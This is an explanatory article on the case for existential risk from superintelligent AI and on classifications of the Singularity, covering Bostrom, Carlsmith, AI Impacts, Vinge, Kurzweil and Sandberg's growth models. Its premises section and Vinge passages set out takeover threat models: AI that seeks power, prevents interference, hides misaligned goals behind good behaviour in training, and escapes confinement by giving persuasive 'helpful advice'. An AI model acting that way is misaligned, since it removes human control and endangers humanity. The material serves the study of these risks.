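# The case for existential risk from superintelligent AI, and the classifications of Singularity scenarios

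## What superintelligence, Singularity and existential risk mean

Existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility that machines far more intelligent than people will escape human control and either kill everyone or permanently take away humanity's power to decide its own future. The worry is nearly as old as computing. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener voiced it, and in 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of a machine that designs better machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes some experts who consider human extinction plausible and others who think AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. It attributes their disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy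 it.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect that far outperforms the most capable people in "practically every field", from scientific research to wisdom and dealing with others. A program that beats every grandmaster at chess falls far short of this, and so would one that was better at proving theorems than every living mathematician but could not negotiate. Under this definition, a superintelligence could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The definition also leaves open whether it is conscious, so the case for existential risk does not depend on whether machines can have experiences.

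Companies and the scientific community fail the test, in Bostrom's view, even though they do things no individual can. They are not intellects, and one person beats them at plenty of tasks. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".)

In a 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's example of a whole brain emulation (a working copy of a brain in software) that runs ten thousand times faster than the biological original. It could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. To the emulation, a dropped teacup would seem to take hours to reach the floor.

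EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes the collective form as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. An example would be a million copies of a program, each about as good as a capable engineer, dividing up the design of a power grid. An ordinary company also combines many intellects but performs far below this level, so the 2014 category is consistent with the 1998 exclusion. Adding more intellects is not equivalent to making one faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of looking up one fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one.

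EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. The difference is modeled on the gap between people and other animals. No number of chimpanzees would design a particle accelerator, however long they had. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so the case for risk does not depend on which comes first.

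### Existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that could either bring an early end to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or ruin, drastically and for good, its chances of developing in a desirable way. Even very large disasters may not be existential. The two world wars and the Spanish flu, for example, barely show on a graph of world population over the past century. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* calls a disaster "endurable" if people recover from it or find ways of coping, even if the destruction is great.

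Bostrom illustrates why this distinction matters with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Most people see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction would prevent all future human history. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, with each life lasting about a century, extinction would prevent 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives. This calculation counts a life that may never begin the same as one already under way, which many people reject. They can still agree that a war with eighty million survivors is different in kind from a war with none.

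In permanent disempowerment, humanity survives, perhaps even in comfort, but loses for good the ability to decide its own future. For example, AI systems might control the energy supply, the factories and the weapons, and keep people much as people keep animals in a reserve. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith treats whether this would be a catastrophe as a separate question. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has one premise that roughly all of humanity would be disempowered and another that this would be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates them in the same way. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose after people have lost control of them, and does not assume that people ought to keep power forever.

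Under Bostrom's definition, a civilization of machines that began on Earth would arguably count as Earth-originating intelligent life too. If it replaced people, whether that was an existential catastrophe might then depend on the second half of the definition, which concerns whether the future it built was worth having. Bostrom says that a successor's intelligence does not guarantee such a future.

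A very large AI disaster could still fall short of an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith counts power-seeking by AI as high-impact once it does more than a trillion dollars of damage, and uses a separate premise for the step from there to permanent disempowerment. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases where AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The term therefore includes disasters from which people could recover.

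### Models, agents and alignment

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units whose connections have adjustable strengths called weights. In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm changes the weights to reduce its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest, and the weights change to make rewarded outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a calculation is right or a program runs. Developers choose the examples and the scores, but they do not write goals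 into the weights directly, so they have to find out what dispositions the training produced.

An agent is a system that pursues objectives, guided by some model of the world. Carlsmith's example is a person who wants to travel to New York and so buys a flight, double-checks when it leaves and wakes up early to pack. The AI agents now on the market are models that can use tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer, and they work through long tasks with little supervision. Calling one an agent with goals means that it keeps steering toward some outcome and changes its plan when something gets in the way, and does not imply that it has feelings or desires.

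Some people object to saying that AI has goals. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, describes AI models as tools that have no goals of their own and do only what people tell them to do. But it also accepts that a badly specified task could turn a superintelligent tool against the people who set the task, and "goal" has to mean little more than that for the case for risk to work.

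An AI is aligned if its goals and behavior are what its developers or users intend, and misaligned if they are not. Writers differ on whose intentions count; Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI that helps a burglar as instructed is aligned with its user but misaligned with nearly everyone else. The argument for existential risk concerns a more extreme case, in which the AI pursues goals that nobody intended.

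AI is improving quickly. Bengio and colleagues record that in July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems. Their report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, also finds that the length of task an AI agent can carry out on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. As of December 2026, the strongest models well exceed those results. But superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires far more than mathematics and software, and the laboratories still describe it as a future development.

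### The argument in outline

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared humanity's prospects to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. Carlsmith finds this kind of comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also didn't steer human evolution, whereas people will have considerable influence over the machines they build. Turning the comparison into an argument takes six premises.

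1. Superintelligence is feasible and may come fast. People could build machines that far exceed the best human minds, and the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, might be short. The premise sets no date.
2. Its goals need not be good. Under the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. This is a claim about what is possible, and it leaves open which goals a real AI would have.
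3. Most goals give reasons to seek power. Whatever an agent is after, it will usually get more of it by staying in operation, acquiring resources and preventing interference. Writers call this instrumental convergence.
4. The intended goals are hard to instil. Training rewards behaviour, and a system can behave well in training while pursuing something other than what its developers had in mind. The claim is that this is difficult to prevent, which is weaker than saying nobody can.
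5. People may fail to notice and correct the failure. They might miss the problem, or see it and deploy the system anyway because a competitor is close behind, or react when it is too late.
6. The result could be an existential catastrophe. Power-seeking by misaligned AI could grow until people can no longer reverse it, at the cost of their lives or of their say over the future.

The danger would be much smaller if any one of these premises were false. An AI with strange goals but no reason to seek power would be a nuisance. If an AI did seek power but people could reliably switch it off, they could recover from the damage and learn from it. Carlsmith therefore makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so that a reader can assign a probability to each and multiply the probabilities.

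Carlsmith's six premises differ from these in two ways. First, they include the claim that there will be strong incentives to build and deploy the dangerous kind of system. Second, they set a much lower threshold for capability. The systems in question plan, understand how gaining and keeping power over people would affect their plans, and outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers "practically every field", so if Carlsmith is right, the trouble could start well before any system meets that definition.

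*Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a more compact version ("x-risk" means existential risk). It assumes that people will at some point develop AI that is at least as good as every human at nearly everything and clearly better at some tasks, and that nobody will take further special action to reduce the danger. AI Impacts does not consider such action unlikely. It makes the second assumption to work out what would happen by default, so that people can decide whether to act.

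Given those assumptions, at least some of the systems are likely to be goal-directed, meaning they systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more probable than others. Machine learning may produce such systems even if nobody intends it to. The boldest step in the argument is the claim that the outcomes these systems prefer will probably be as bad as human extinction. Goals that are both useful and safe look hard to find, while useful but dangerous ones look easy to find. An AI whose only goal is to raise one company's revenue might serve that company well for a time, then go on gathering resources and power with no regard for ethics beyond obeying the laws that were still too expensive to break. Even a developer who found a good goal would have no known way to give it to a powerful AI. If one developer managed it, others would still build systems with other goals, and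 the safer systems might well lose out to cheaper or more profitable ones.

The last step is that a population of such systems would achieve its goals. One system might become far more capable than people and quickly destroy humanity because people oppose its goals. Or the systems might gain control gradually, as power and resources flow to whoever is better at acquiring them. In either case, the future would by default be about as bad as extinction.

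AI Impacts rates its own argument "suggestive but not watertight", mainly because the steps depend on quantities that nobody has measured. One is how far an AI's goals diverge from human ones, since people's goals already differ from one another without ending the world. Another is how goal-directed the systems are. A horse is only weakly goal-directed, and is probably worth more to its owner that way than if it zealously optimised for something. AI Impacts adds that the reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which pursue narrow aims with greater ability than an individual and have not so far ended humanity. Bostrom's exclusion of companies from his definition of superintelligence suggests the reply that a company is not an intellect, and that a single person still outdoes it at many things. That reply works only if the AI is better than people at nearly everything, which Carlsmith's lower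 threshold does not require.

### Which Singularity the argument needs

A Singularity is a predicted break in history caused by technology, usually by greater-than-human intelligence. Beyond that, writers use the term inconsistently. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles, different writers have stressed the accelerating pace of technology, the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion (AI building smarter AI), and the impossibility of knowing what strongly superhuman minds would do. Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of the view that stresses accelerating technology, and Vernor Vinge of the view that stresses an unknowable future.

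The argument for existential risk does not require technology in general to accelerate. It could hold even if AI advanced quickly while medicine, energy and transport progressed at their usual rates. Strict unknowability would undermine the argument. If nothing can be predicted about superhuman minds, we cannot predict that they would seek power, so the argument requires them to be at least partly predictable.

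The intelligence explosion is the only meaning of Singularity that matters much to the argument for existential risk. If AI improves AI at an increasing pace, the takeoff may be fast, and people would have less time to notice a misaligned system and stop it. This strengthens the argument but isn't essential to it. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one, and does not treat a sudden takeoff as essential. AI Impacts also allows for systems that take over gradually. Both arguments do require machines to become better than people at the things that confer power, however long that takes.

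## Three schools of thought about the Singularity

In September 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, complained that people were combining several separate ideas and calling the result the Singularity. On the blog of MIRI, a research institute concerned with those dangers, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the ideas into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. Each has a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

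The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technological change speeds up because technology feeds on itself, so people are wrong to expect the future to bring roughly as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky lists the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates, and adds the writer Alvin Toffler with a question mark.

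The Event Horizon school, advocated by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, takes its name from the boundary around a black hole, which nobody outside can see past. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will soon improve on them, and that the future will then differ in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be as smart as that mind to know what it would do. For instance, you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

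The Intelligence Explosion school starts from the idea that technology comes from intelligence. If technology can make minds smarter than the smartest people, those minds can improve the technology again, creating a feedback loop. People with brain implants who design better implants could also create such a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence surges until it reaches physical limits. Yudkowsky names I. J. Good and himself as advocates.

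The process dies out if each improvement leads, on average, to less than one further improvement, and grows if it leads to more than one. If the average is one half, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 improvements. At 0.9 the total is 10. At 1.1 the total grows without limit, and the fiftieth round alone would contain about 117 improvements. The core claim requires only that the loop exists, while the strong claim requires an average above one.

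The Extropians, a group of technological enthusiasts, once defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky did not count this definition, which has no implications to debate, as a school.

### What the advocates wrote

The word "singularity" is older than any of the schools. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial to the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is a single sentence of Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers, including Kurzweil, often quote it as von Neumann's own words. It comes right after a remark in which von Neumann worried that humanity might lose interest in science altogether, and Ulam does not mention intelligent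 machines in connection with it.

Von Neumann's remark combines accelerating technology, the cause that interests the first school, with something like the break that interests the second. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the *Singularity* entry of a historical dictionary of science fiction, Vinge called von Neumann's notion "not quite the same thing" as his own, because Vinge saw the creation of something smarter than people as the fundamental cause.

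Vinge first used the term on a panel in 1982 and then in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the piece, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the history that followed would be as hard to see into as the inside of a black hole. He was writing partly as a novelist, and complained that any story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

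Vinge made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would greatly speed up progress, including the creation of even more intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. He compared the change to an earlier one in evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. Vinge thought we would then have to discard our existing models of the world.

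In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, Vinge said of the Singularity that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". This is the strong claim of the Event Horizon school. But his 1993 essay makes many guesses about what would follow. Vinge expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to exchange information much faster than speech allows. He also argued that nobody could confine them safely, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would, given years of subjective time, find some "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

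Vinge called this kind of fast-thinking mind "weakly superhuman", which corresponds to what Bostrom later called speed superintelligence. "Strong superhumanity" would involve a better mind, as in Bostrom's quality superintelligence. Vinge doubted that speed could substitute for this, since a thousand years of a dog's life, run very fast, might never add up to one human insight. He thought that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from considering strong superhumanity. That he ranked such guesses at all suggests he did not believe the future was completely unknowable.

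*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) draws on the history of technology to propose that every evolutionary process, technology included, speeds up exponentially because it uses the methods from one stage to create the next. A single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve of slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off. When that method reaches its limit, a new one takes over and the overall exponential growth continues. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

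Alongside the data, Kurzweil gives a small model that relates *V*, the computing power that a dollar buys, to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, since better computers help people design better computers. Then d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, so *W* grows exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and the result is a double exponential. (Kurzweil's printed solution has *t*² in the exponent, which gives slower growth than the double exponential his assumptions imply.) Neither an exponential nor a double exponential reaches infinity at any date. Kurzweil accepts this and says that the break in history will exist only from the limited perspective of people today.

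*The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026) reprints a 2005 review in which the economist John Quiggin objected that the key to Kurzweil's case is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil had already predicted that Moore's Law would end by 2019 and that something else, probably three-dimensional circuits, would replace it, as newer methods had replaced older ones at least four times before. Those replacements are some evidence that another will come, but they do not guarantee that it will come on schedule. A further problem with the wider law is that nobody has a unit for progress in general. Kurzweil forecast that the twenty-first century would bring twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2000, but a year of progress across medicine, transport and law is harder to measure than the speed of a computer.

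### Why the strong claims conflict

Yudkowsky held that the three core claims support one another, and someone can accept all three without contradiction. If technology accelerates, minds smarter than ours arrive sooner. Those minds can then invent new technology and accelerate progress further, and a world full of them would be very strange to us.

The strong claims, however, contradict one another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's Law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099. This contradicts the Event Horizon, because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superhuman mind. It also contradicts the Intelligence Explosion, because progress should run much faster once the inventors think at the speed of transistors.

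Kurzweil's 2001 forecast illustrates the problem. He predicted that a thousand dollars of computing would match the capacity of all human brains around 2049, and that one cent of computing would do so around 2059. During that decade, machines would presumably do most of the work of designing computers. To predict this 100,000-fold fall in price, Kurzweil has to know that these machines will keep improving computers, and roughly how fast. If the future is opaque, nobody can know that, since the machines might lose interest in faster computers or find something better. And if intelligence explodes, ten years seems far too long for the price to fall that much, because the designers would be so much faster than any human engineer.

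The idea of an intelligence explosion also conflicts with the strong Event Horizon claim. If we cannot predict what superhuman minds will do, we cannot predict that intelligence will surge until it meets physical limits.

Weaker versions of all three schools can be true together. Someone might forecast the price of computing without knowing what people will use it for, just as a forecaster in 1980 could have extended the trend in computer chips without foreseeing social media. Much of the disagreement disappears if people say which features of the future they think they can predict.

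### Cases that fit more than one school

Vinge is hard to place in this classification. The runaway process in the 1993 essay is an intelligence explosion, and Vinge credits Good with having "captured the essence" of it. The future becomes unpredictable as a result. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) therefore seems right to place Vinge equally in both schools.

Kurzweil's views are just as mixed. Shortly before defining the Singularity, the 2001 essay imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster. The first thing they would invent is a way to become even more intelligent, which is the loop described by the third school. Kurzweil also changed position on the second school. In the 1980s he found it hard to look past the "event horizon", but by 2001 he thought that people can think abstractly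 enough to say meaningful things about life beyond it.

Even Smart, whom Yudkowsky puts in the first school, gives a definition that would fit the third. Danaylov quotes Smart as expecting technology to develop autonomously, surpass people in mental complexity, or improve itself almost instantaneously, with the other two soon following whichever comes first. Smart denies that events after this must be incomprehensible. The three schools are therefore quite a good way to classify claims, but a rather poor way to classify the people who make them.

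An AI that gradually automates research is harder to classify, because the thing being classified is a series of events rather than someone's writing. If AI writes a laboratory's code while people choose the experiments and judge the results, this looks like Accelerating Change. Kurzweil gives the similar example of computer-assisted design tools, which speed up the development of the next generation of computers. If AI systems also choose the experiments and judge the results, and each generation is better at research than the last, then the minds making the improvements are also being improved. Under the core claim, this is an intelligence explosion, even if each generation takes a year.

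These two laboratories could look the same from outside for a long time, since both would report steadily faster progress and could produce a smooth curve. They differ in how much of the research still depends on people, whose abilities stay roughly constant. Where people remain essential to a step, that step limits the pace. Gradual automation therefore begins in the first school and moves into the third as the human share shrinks. It would satisfy the strong claim only if each improvement led to more than one further improvement, and a slow start does not show whether that will happen.

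### Routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge's definition of the Singularity requires greater-than-human intelligence, but not necessarily AI. His 1993 essay lists four ways to reach it, and having several routes made him more confident that one would succeed. Bostrom reasoned similarly in his 2014 book, which lists five.

| Route | Vinge, 1993 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent | Could lead all the way to superintelligence |
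| Whole brain emulation | Not listed | Could also lead there, by copying a brain into software |
| Networks | Large computer networks "wake up" together with their users | Better networks and organisations gradually raise collective intelligence |
| Interfaces | Links so close that the users count as superhuman | Brain implants look unlikely to be the way there |
| Biology | Science improves the natural human intellect | Genetic selection could produce weak forms of superintelligence, slowly |

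Vinge and Bostrom list similar routes to superintelligence but rank them differently. Vinge grouped networks and interfaces together as "intelligence amplification" and thought this was very likely an easier route than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in people. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of these projects and might bring about the Singularity before anything else. Bostrom expected machines to surpass brains in the end because their potential intelligence is much greater. Implants also carry medical risks, and a healthy person can get most of the same benefits from an external computer.

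So far Bostrom's ranking looks better. The systems that now rival experts are trained neural networks, and no one has made a person superhuman with an implant. But Vinge's network route played a part, since developers train those systems largely on text that people put on the internet.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building a mind from scratch, but he concluded that it might not be. Amplifying individuals could create a sinister elite, and millions of years of evolution have led people to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". The case for existential risk from AI depends on the opposite worry, that a mind built from scratch might have no kindness at all.

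### How the dates are holding up

In 1993, Vinge made two predictions that readers often treat as one. The first was that people would have the technological *means* to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, so by 2023. The second was that Vinge would be surprised if the event itself came before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge gave specific years deliberately, because AI enthusiasts had already been promising such things for thirty years, and a prediction of "within thirty years" can't be proved wrong if nobody records when the thirty years began.

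As of December 2026, the event has not happened. The strongest models outperform nearly everyone at some kinds of mathematics and programming, but no system is much smarter than the best people in practically every field. Vinge's prediction about the means is harder to judge. Developers were already training large language models by 2023, so he will have been roughly right if today's methods can reach superhuman intelligence through more computing power and refinement, and wrong if they need some further discovery.

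Vinge also wrote that before the Singularity, automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, and truly productive work would belong to an ever smaller elite. There are signs of the first change. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) mentions a wave of thousands of job cuts attributed to AI, in industries as different as technology and airlines. However, a company's stated reason for cutting jobs is weak evidence of what its machines can do.

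In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) expected "strong AI" around 2029 and machine intelligence vastly beyond biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the first prediction as an AI able to "do everything that any human being can do" and the second, for 2045, as a billion-fold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026, Kurzweil stands by his forecast but now predicts a million-fold increase.

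The 2029 date no longer looks eccentric, given how quickly AI is improving. But the prediction is demanding, because "everything" includes nursing a patient and repairing a roof as well as writing software. Vinge thought that more intelligent machines would follow human-level ones "shortly thereafter", and had only analogies for what the world would be like a month or two later. Kurzweil agreed that a computer at the human level would go on to far surpass it, yet put the Singularity sixteen years after 2029. That gap is plausible if progress follows smooth curves, but very hard to explain if the strong version of the Intelligence Explosion is right.

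Quiggin's reprint is subtitled "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", a joke that applies to forecasts whose dates keep moving later. Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates have not changed, so the first of their forecasts will come true or fail within about four years.

Some people in the industry think the Singularity has begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silicon Valley's leaders see a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up, which is Accelerating Change. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity", which ABC News explained as the point where AI can improve itself. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that by December he was describing humanity as "on the eve of the singularity". The two remarks are compatible only if the word changed its meaning in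 between. AI may have begun to help improve AI, as the third school describes, without yet producing the minds beyond prediction that the second describes. In December Altman also asked for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". His request assumes that people could choose not to cross the event horizon, whereas Vinge thought that if the Singularity can happen, it will.

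### Which school the case for risk rests on

Of the three schools, the Intelligence Explosion supports the case for existential risk most directly, because it is the one that gives a reason to expect a fast takeoff. The takeoff would be faster if the school's strong claim were true, but the case doesn't depend on that claim, because a self-improvement loop that eventually dies out could still take AI well past human ability first. The loop doesn't determine the resulting machines' goals, so the premises about goals and power need separate arguments.

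If Accelerating Change is right, powerful machines are more plausible and institutions have less time to adapt. Its strong form is also mildly reassuring, since people who know the date of an event decades ahead can prepare for it. Kurzweil himself is optimistic instead because he expects people to merge with the machines and regards machine intelligence as a continuation of human civilisation. He holds this view even though he wrote in 2006 that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled", which sounds like a premise in the case for risk. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) he calls putting language and purpose into a machine "a way of us expanding who we are".

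Vinge drew nearly the opposite conclusion from similar forecasts. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, and that the physical extinction of humanity was one possibility. The main question is whether these machines would care about the people who did not merge with them. Calling the machines human does not answer it, because humans have often treated other humans terribly. Kurzweil expects superhuman intelligences to satisfy the wishes of biological people, which would take only a trivial part of their intellectual power. But being able to help people easily would not give the machines a reason to do so.

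If superhuman minds are hard to foresee, as the Event Horizon school holds, they may find methods that nobody thought to guard against, which supports the case for existential risk. But the strong claim would also undermine the case by ruling out the prediction that these minds will seek power. The Deep Blue example suggests a middle position, since a spectator who cannot guess the computer's next move can still predict, with some confidence, that it will beat an amateur.

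The spectator can make that prediction because they know that Deep Blue's programmers built it to win at chess. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a future superintelligence's goals. Predicting that it would seek power therefore requires a reason to think that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, which is the claim of instrumental convergence.

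## Growth curves and the many meanings of Singularity

Yudkowsky's three schools leave out several things that people have meant by "Singularity". In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings in the literature. He presented the overview at a conference in 2010 and turned it into a book chapter in 2013.

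| Meaning | What the Singularity would be |
|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth in technology, with economic and social change to match |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology makes the next technology quicker to develop |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | The arrival of smarter-than-human minds |
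| Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from what people know now |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation, such as machines succeeding humanity |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rising payoffs and rising instability, then a crisis |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some field becomes infinitely fast within a finite time |

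The Extropian definition, which Yudkowsky declined to count as a school, equates the Singularity with the inflexion point. By this definition, the Singularity could already be over. One study in Sandberg's review charted discoveries in physics and put the midpoint of the whole subject at 1925. Sandberg thinks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible, but critics often assume that anyone who says "singularity" must believe in a mathematical infinity, and so dismiss the idea as unphysical.

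*Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a tighter definition, which requires anyone claiming a singularity to name a quantity and claim that its growth will accelerate, causing a break in human history. Naming the quantity is the useful part, because a growth curve means little unless we know what is growing.

### From sketches to equations

Sandberg's models range from rough sketches to equations backed by thousands of years of data. One sketch, "linear takeover", needs no acceleration. It assumes that human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year from a very low start. People are bad at noticing small differences between unintelligent machines, so for decades little seems to change. Progress then looks sudden when the machines cross the fairly narrow range between ordinary and brilliant people.

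Economists have more precise models, in which the economy produces the technology that makes it grow. Sandberg's main example comes from the economist Michael Kremer and covers most of human history. Larger populations contain more inventors, inventions raise output, and as long as everyone lives at subsistence level, extra output lets the population grow. The growth *rate* is then proportional to the population, so the number of people added each year is proportional to its square.

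Many economists choose equations that exclude this kind of explosive growth because they consider it unrealistic. Sandberg thinks this is a mistake, because a model doesn't need to hold forever and can fit well for a very long time before it fails.

### How growth becomes infinite

If a quantity *x* grows according to d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, the amount added each year is proportional to the amount already there. The solution is the exponential *x* = *x*₀ · exp(*kt*), where *x*₀ is the starting value. With *k* = 0.05 a year, *x* doubles about every 14 years forever, but it is finite at every date.

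Now raise the power slightly, to d*x*/d*t* = *kx*¹⁺ᵉ, where *e* is some number above zero (not the base of natural logarithms). Economists call this increasing returns, because doubling *x* more than doubles the yearly gain. Dividing both sides by *x*¹⁺ᵉ and integrating from time zero gives

(*x*₀⁻ᵉ − *x*⁻ᵉ) / *e* = *kt*.

As *x* grows without limit, *x*⁻ᵉ approaches zero and the left side approaches *x*₀⁻ᵉ / *e*. So *x* becomes infinite at a finite time, *t* = 1 / (*e* · *k* · *x*₀ᵉ). With *x*₀ = 1 and *k* = 0.05, that is 1 / (0.5 × 0.05) = 40 years for *e* = 0.5, and 200 years for *e* = 0.1.

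| Years | *e* = 0 (exponential) | *e* = 0.1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4 |
| 30 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 16 |
| 39 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 148 | 1,024 | already infinite at 40 |

When *e* is 0.1, doubling *x* multiplies the yearly gain by 2.14 instead of 2. The difference would be hard to notice in noisy data, and the two curves stay close together for the first few decades, but only the curve with *e* = 0.1 reaches infinity, in year 200.

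No physical quantity can follow such a curve to infinity. People, chips and power stations take up room, and even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light only reaches a volume that grows as the cube of time. Sandberg also cites a physical limit on information of roughly 10⁴³ bits for a one-kilogram system a metre across. Something the equation leaves out must therefore pull growth off the curve before the date arrives. Sandberg compares this to the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity. Physicists take those infinities to mark where the theory stops applying, and still use it everywhere else.

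Sandberg is most confident in his finding that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. He also concludes that growth would probably become extremely rapid if skilled minds were cheap to copy, as software is.

### How the early forecasts have fared

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted nearly two thousand years of world population to a curve very close to *N* = *C* / (*T* − *t*), with *T* late in 2026. This is the equation above with *e* = 1, the same form as Kremer's. On this curve the population doubles whenever the time left before *T* halves, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) puts it at about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

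In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that the exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke and von Foerster's birthday. The prediction's real margin of error was five and a half years either way. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when the prediction was new that von Foerster did not believe the population would actually become infinite.

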